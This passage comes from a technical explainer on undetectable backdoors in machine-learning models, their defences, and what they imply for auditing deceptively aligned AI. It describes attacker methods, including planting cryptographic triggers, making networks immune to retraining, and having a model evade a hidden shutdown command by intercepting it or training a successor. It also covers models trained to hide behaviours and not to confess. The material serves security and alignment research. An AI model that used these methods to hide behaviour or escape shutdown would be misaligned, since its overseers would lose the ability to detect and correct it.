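- $(f,x)$ and $(f,x^*)$ have exactly the same distribution, because $x$ and $x^*$ are both random inputs chosen independently of $f$.
- $(f,x^*)$ and $(\tilde f,x^*)$ are computationally indistinguishable because $f$ and $\tilde f$ behave identically and obfuscation hides how they were written.
- $(\tilde f,x^*)$ and $(f^*,x^*)$ differ only in the bit written in for $x^*$. Anyone who could tell them apart could use the punctured key to learn about $C_K(x^*)$, which puncturing rules out.

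An efficient defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the full code and the trigger. A computationally unlimited defender would win easily, because these circuits have polynomial VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is only $2^{-n}$.

This attacker writes the function directly, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison training data, so the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels. Training that installs the rule this way is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it.

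Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the secret made the rule a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples of triggering inputs, and an attacker can make those hard to obtain.

### Checking how the model reached its answer

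Decision trees allow a much faster defence than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees with at most $s$ leaves and uniformly random inputs, Theorem 6.1 gives a defence that only counts the distinct bits tested on the way to the leaf (the depth) and raises the alarm if $2^{-\text{depth}}\le\delta/s$.

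With 1000 leaves and $\delta=0.01$, that means a depth of 17 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability at most $2^{-17}$, so it reaches one of them and causes a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

Triggers end up deep in $f^*$ because $f$ and $f^*$ can disagree on only a small fraction of inputs. They disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as $x^*$ in both functions. If the two paths test $k$ bits in total, these inputs make up at least $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, so $2^{-k}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires $\varepsilon<\delta^2/s^2=10^{-10}$, so $k$ is at least 34. The trigger is a random input, so its path in $f$ almost always tests 16 bits or fewer. Its path in $f^*$ must then test at least 18, and the defender catches it.

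Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it is based on how the model computed its answer on the suspect input. It doesn't run the model on any other input, whereas algorithms that learn these trees generally need many examples.

A natural way to extend the idea to logical formulas is to look at the values entering each AND or OR gate and raise the alarm if a random input would rarely produce them. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. With four input bits, his example starts from $f=x_4x_3$, where writing bits side by side means AND and $\lor$ means OR. The backdoored version is

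$$f^*=\bigl((x_1\lor x_4x_2)\,x_2\lor x_4x_3\bigr)\,x_3.$$

Multiplying this out gives $x_1x_2x_3\lor x_4x_3$, so $f^*$ differs from $f$ only on the input 1110. With $n$ bits, the backdoor is easy to spot in the multiplied-out form, because the term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$ equals 1 with probability only $2^{-(n-1)}$. But in Read's nested form, every gate receives each possible combination of values with probability at least 1/8, however long the formula is. A mechanistic defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

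Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size formulas, or equivalently polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, are efficiently defendable. If a standard problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard, these formulas are not efficiently learnable, so an efficient defence would give a natural example of a class that is defendable but not learnable.

Experiments on language models also show that a detector's success can depend on what it examines. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution (2026)* includes a test on a backdoored model trained to have similar internal activations on clean and triggering inputs. Detectors that rely on those activations got worse, while the paper's own method scored between 0.987 and 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training targeted activations, so the scores don't show how well the method would work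 against an attacker who trained a model to evade it.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a way to neutralise triggers without detecting them. The bank adds random noise to an application many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and averages the scores. If $h$ is the suspect model, with scores between $-1$ and $1$, the averaged model is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[h(x+t)\bigr],$$

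where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. This technique is called randomized smoothing. Theorem 7.1 of the 2022 paper shows that changing the input by a distance $r$ changes the averaged score by at most $e\sqrt2\,r/\sigma$, however maliciously someone built $h$. A trigger much smaller than $\sigma$ therefore has little effect.

More noise also makes the model less accurate. If the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is now the number of input dimensions. The bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy on test data, and the protection against small triggers does not depend on the assumptions about the correct scores.

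*Backdoors in ML*, an MIT lecture by Vafa (2026), presents a sharper bound by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for classifiers that take the most common answer among the noisy copies. If 99% of the copies of an input get the same answer, no change to the input shorter than about $2.3\sigma$ can alter the result.

The defender still has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger that makes larger changes, and error-correcting codes can help the signature backdoor survive the noise. Smoothing also makes answers stable, but not necessarily correct. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one chosen input. The model then gives the wrong answer for all the noisy copies of that input, yet its overall accuracy barely changes.

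### Networks that further training cannot change

A client might instead hope to erase a backdoor by training the model a little more. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Theorem 5.7 of the 2022 paper shows that an attacker can make any network immune to this. The attacker runs three copies of the network side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight in the copies affects only one of them, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit's weights have enough slack that small changes to them don't affect the output either. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever measure of error the client uses, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

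The new network is about three times the size of the old one and has one more layer. A client who opened the file could notice the copies, and one who tried to adapt the model to new data would find that training had no effect. The signature backdoor can usually survive further training without these copies. Nobody can produce data that activates the signature check without the signing key, so training leaves the check's weights unchanged while the rest of the network learns normally. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far the white-box backdoors can survive gradient descent.

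### Correcting every answer

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach relies on random self-reducibility, which lets someone work out the answer to any particular question from the answers to random ones. Vafa, a co-author, gives the example of a calculator with occasional bugs. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, a user picks a random number $r$, uses the calculator to work out $(595+r)+(1431-r)$, repeats this with other values of $r$ and takes the most common answer.

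The same idea works against a malicious model when the correct answers have enough structure. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function over a finite number system, and the model is wrong on at most one input in six. To find the answer at $x^*$, the defender picks a random line through it and queries the model at the next two points along the line. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so both answers are right with probability at least 2/3. If the model returns 7 and 10 and both are right, the answer at $x^*$ must be 4. Repeating this and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Unlike smoothing, this method queries points from all over the input space, and the attacker can't corrupt many of those without visibly reducing the model's accuracy.

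Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to three kinds of data:

- **Nearly linear functions of real numbers.** The defender needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions $n$. But random points in many dimensions tend to be far from $x^*$, which magnifies small errors. To get within $\delta$ of the right answer, the basic method needs a model that is within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 0.000005. A refined method loses less accuracy if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.
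- **Functions close to polynomials.** A similar method works, but the errors can grow by a factor of about $(nk^2)^k$ for polynomials of degree $k$.
- **Fourier-heavy functions of bits.** These are weighted sums of parities (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even) in which no nonzero weight is too small. They include functions that depend on only a few bits, and shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. This produces an entire new model.

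In each case, the defender's output is almost the same for any sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, so the attacker gains little or nothing by choosing a backdoored one. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a modest number of samples. The security assumption is about the data, which the attacker doesn't control. This setting differs from ARC's game in several ways.

| | ARC's game | Oblivious defence |
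|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution and correct labels | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspect input | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender can use | The model's full description | Queries to the model and, for some methods, clean labelled data |
| What the defender must produce | A verdict on the input | An accurate answer that hardly depends on the attacker's choice of model |

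Oblivious defence therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility result for circuits, because there the attacker picks pseudorandom labels, which have no structure to exploit. Nobody has shown that loan decisions have the necessary structure. Vafa lists as open questions what structure a defence needs, how well such methods would work in practice, and whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense.

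## What the results imply for auditing and interpretability

Alignment researchers have asked whether the 2022 theorem also limits what anyone can learn about a deceptively aligned model. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Some backdoors defeat every efficient test of a model's weights.
2. A deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored one.
3. Therefore no audit can rule out hidden behaviour.

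The 2022 paper encourages a strong reading of the first premise. Goldwasser and colleagues write that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk. ARC applied the theorem to alignment and wrote that the result seems to "paint a bleak picture", because it may be prohibitively hard to determine whether a given model is deceptively aligned. ARC then turned to runtime detection as a way around the problem. In his 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a narrower claim about interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. He expects that in the worst case, cryptography could hide some facts about a network's behaviour from anyone reading its weights.

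### Some models and all models

The first premise is true if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but it applies to fewer models than the quotation suggests. The white-box proofs cover only particular kinds of networks, and none covers a large language model trained and released in the usual way. ARC's post makes this limit harder to see by describing the random-features backdoor as using digital signatures, which are part of the black-box construction.

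Deciding whether any input makes a network give a particular output is NP-hard, as Aaronson notes. So even without backdoors, no efficient audit can answer that question correctly for all networks unless P = NP. The 2022 theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can also produce hard cases at will and make them look like the results of honest training.

An audit that fails on some models may still catch many others. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have hidden behaviour, and the trainers of 10 of them used cryptography to hide it. An audit that misses these 10 but catches 80% of the other 90, with no false alarms, removes 72 models. Of the 928 that pass, 28 have hidden behaviour, so the risk falls from 10% to about 3%. Catching all 90 would still leave 10 models with hidden behaviour among 910, or about 1.1%. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how common trainers who use cryptography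 this way are and how much damage one model with hidden behaviour can do.

### Tampering and behaviour

An auditor may be able to learn what a model does without being able to tell which procedure produced it. With the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, for example, an auditor could establish that a model has pairs of inputs with unusually close outputs without finding out whether the trainer planted such a pair. Smoothing likewise limits the effect of small triggers, whoever trained the model.

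But suppose that backdoored models have some dangerous behaviour and honest ones never do. An efficient test for that behaviour that clears most honest models must also clear almost the same share of backdoored ones, because otherwise it would distinguish the two, which undetectability rules out. In this case, an auditor does no better by testing for the behaviour than by testing for tampering.

The theorem limits what an auditor can work out from the model alone, but the auditor could still ask the trainer for a proof that the model lacks the dangerous behaviour. An honest trainer might be able to supply one, while a dishonest trainer couldn't produce a valid proof of something false, so the auditor could reject any model that came without a proof. However, nobody yet has a method for producing such proofs for large networks.

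### Whether training acts like an attacker

The second premise compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor, but Snoogle chooses a secret key and builds a model around it, and nobody does this in ordinary training. Kaneko lists the ways a model could acquire or access a secret rule for recognising triggers: the labels on training examples, specially optimised training inputs, the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, a secret supplied when the model runs, or an outside service. The 2022 attackers use the random numbers and the weights, but in ordinary training nobody has a secret rule to pass on.

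However, Kaneko's defence against poisoned data doesn't make deceptive alignment easy to find, because the defence needs examples of triggers, and a deceptively aligned model's triggers may never have appeared during training.

ARC agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated function in its impossibility proof. But it argues that trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand little of what happens inside them. This claim is reasonable, but it depends on how well people understand networks today, so better interpretability tools could make it false. The cryptographic proof, by contrast, covers every efficient auditor, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet.

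A capable model might also use a cryptographic trigger that nobody planted. For example, it could behave well until it saw the prime factors of a huge number that nobody could factor during its training. Testers couldn't produce this trigger even if they knew about it, so querying the model wouldn't expose the behavior. Someone using interpretability tools to read the weights might still find the computation that checks for the factors.

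### Triggers that depend on the model's reasoning

The trigger in ARC's game is random, whereas a deceptively aligned model would respond to whatever convinced it that training was over. This difference makes ARC's results, both encouraging and discouraging, weaker evidence about deceptively aligned models.

A loose argument suggests that ARC's result for defenders with unlimited time could help against deceptive models. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and a billion training examples. If its deceptive and cooperative versions disagreed on many more than one input in a billion, some of those inputs would probably turn up in training, which would correct the deceptive behaviour. The remaining disagreement should therefore be small compared with one over the number of parameters, which is roughly the condition for the defender to win. However, the theorem guarantees a win only when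 disagreement is much rarer than that.

ARC sees a more serious problem with the defence itself, which relies on new models trained on the suspect model's answers. If ordinary training led to deceptive alignment once, training a new model from scratch may lead to it again. The new models would agree with the suspect model on the trigger, so the defender would see nothing wrong.

Other forms of regularisation, meaning methods that push a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour, may fail for a similar reason. ARC worries that many of them favour strategic pursuit of goals, because it is a deep and general way to solve problems. ARC reaches four conclusions:

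1. Static detection of deceptive alignment is computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions.
2. Regularisation may make it possible in practice to detect deceptive alignment at runtime, or to change the model so that it is no longer deceptively aligned. This depends on the properties of the method.
3. Runtime detection is computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions.
4. Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make runtime detection feasible, even under worst-case assumptions.

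The two infeasibility claims rest on proofs about models that an attacker built. The hopes for regularisation and training information are more tentative, and ARC proposes further versions of the game to explore them. In one, the attacker may choose the trigger, but the trigger must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. In another, the defender can see the attacker's whole computation, which stands in for observing the training process.

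### What access to training adds

Anyone with the key can expose the backdoor. In the random-features construction, an auditor with the secret vector $s$ could calculate its inner product with each feature vector and see that every result was close to a whole number plus a half. In ARC's circuit construction, a defender with the key $K$ could compute $C_K(x^*)$ and see that the model gave the opposite answer. An attacker wouldn't volunteer the key, but a complete record of how they built the model would contain it. The impossibility proofs don't apply to a defender who has such a record.

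With deceptive alignment there is no key to find, and it is less clear what a defender should look for in the training record. The record would also be enormous. Aaronson says that Eric Neyman of ARC asked whether there is always a short "digest" of training that is as useful as the whole record and feasible to compute.

Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$. The training data are a very long number $x$, and the "trained model" is the remainder when $b^x$ is divided by $N$, for some fixed $b$. Someone who kept $x$ can easily do the same calculation with any other base $c$, but the trained model alone doesn't seem to be enough. The remainder when $x$ is divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$ would be a perfect short digest, but nobody knows how to compute it, or any equally useful digest, without factoring $N$. A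 useful digest of training may therefore exist even if the trainer can't compute it.

A client who doesn't trust the trainer could instead demand proof that training followed the rules. Cryptographers have protocols for this, in which a trainer proves that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. But such a proof wouldn't rule out the random-features backdoor, because Snoogle tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to close this gap:

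- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they sampled the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together, using a protocol that works as long as at least one of them is honest.

In a simple version of the joint protocol, each server commits to a secret string of random bits before seeing the others' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them so that each final bit depends on every server's bit. If at least one server chose its bits at random, the result is random too.

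These proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. They suit a client who knows exactly how the model should be trained and only needs someone else's computers. If the bank relies on Snoogle to choose the architecture, data and algorithm, a proof that Snoogle followed its own plan doesn't show that the plan wasn't designed to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

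Shafi Goldwasser (2024), in *On Trust*, nevertheless favours transparency and verification during training over audits afterwards, which may miss sophisticated attacks. She acknowledges that cryptographic methods are hard to scale to large models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, write that a full audit trail might include the weights, random seeds and data batches at every training step. They expect storing all this to be a major problem. For example, a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so saving them at 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Auditors may also be unable to repeat a training run exactly, because training usually isn't deterministic. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on replicable training runs that outsiders could check.

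Even perfect verification would rule out only tampering. If training without tampering produced a deceptively aligned model, that model would pass verification and still be dangerous.

### A hidden shutdown command

Developers could also plant a backdoor for their own protection. Aaronson imagines training a model to shut itself off when it receives a secret instruction, such as "ROSEBUD456". If cryptography hid the instruction in the weights, the model couldn't find it even by examining itself. This would require a white-box undetectable backdoor, since the model might be able to read its own weights.

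Aaronson points out that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A model could run inside a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command and does something else. It could also train a second AI system with the same goals and no hidden command. Neither method requires finding the backdoor. Aaronson therefore poses the problem of defining a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up capabilities it would otherwise keep. He also says that researchers have found technical issues in the 2022 paper that need further work to clarify.

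### Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

ARC's main research programme aims to explain how a network's internal structure produces its behaviour, and to use the explanation to predict when the behaviour will change. The explanations don't have to make sense to humans, as long as a computer can use them. The programme assumes that such explanations exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this assumption as a precise conjecture, inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.

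The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate's input can be recovered from its output. A circuit $C$ takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs with the right ending. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output with the same ending. The probability that none of them did would be about

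$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, about a million inputs have the right ending, and around a thousand of them should produce an output that has it too. The probability that none do is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as one that simply reverses every bit. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that it is short enough to check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm $V$ such that:

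- for every circuit with property $P$, some polynomial-length piece of advice $\pi$ makes $V(C,\pi)=1$;
- for 99% of random circuits, no such advice exists.

The 99% threshold allows $V$ to accept some circuits that lack the property, so the evidence it accepts can fall short of proof. If the threshold were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

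Undetectable backdoors can exist even if the conjecture is true, because a short explanation may be very hard to find. The backdoor key, for example, explains in a few numbers why the tampered network behaves strangely. Anyone can check it, but no efficient auditor can extract it from the weights. For auditing, ARC therefore needs explanations that are feasible to find as well as short.

Aaronson is sceptical that they even exist. He suspects that a circuit with such an unlikely property might typically have it for some inscrutable reason. He and John Dunbar worked out which random neural networks could replace random circuits in the conjecture. Their paper, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), shows that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs only if the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero on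 normally distributed inputs. Standard ReLUs fail this condition, but subtracting a suitable constant fixes them. Dunbar and Aaronson state a neural-network version of the conjecture but are agnostic about whether it is true.

The conjecture still appears to be open. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about rejoining the organisation as executive director, Christiano calls the existence of good explanations a bet that he thinks is very likely to succeed. He gives less than even odds to a second bet, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. ARC has said that it might lose faith in its approach and change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

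### What audits find in practice

Interpretability has limits that don't depend on cryptography. Its tools describe a network only approximately, and what they leave out could include the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Finding evidence of deception is therefore much easier than showing that there is none. The tools can still be useful alongside behavioural tests, especially if the two tend to miss different things.

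In a 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. One reason they give is that language models already contain countless harmless triggers, such as a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which changes a model's behaviour much as a backdoor would. Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until someone triggers it. This reason is weaker, because a backdoor that leaves no trace in a model's behaviour may still leave one in its weights, and ruling that out requires a proof like the one from 2022.

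The experiments used backdoors that made language models stop refusing harmful requests. Two methods that search for a prompt with this effect never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other prompts that worked just as well. A third method, which also measured how sharply each candidate prompt disturbed the model's refusal mechanism, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured audits on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The team trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then used either a weaker or a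 stronger method to train each model not to confess.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Condition | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
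| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the suspect model's internals helped on some of the easier models, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

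These results neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Nobody used cryptography to hide the behaviours, and many show up in ordinary conversation without a secret trigger, so the successful audits don't conflict with the impossibility proofs. The failures show what one agent missed with a limited budget, and a better auditor might have succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. The task also differs from the one in the theorems, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent had to identify it. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, which matters to an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to use.
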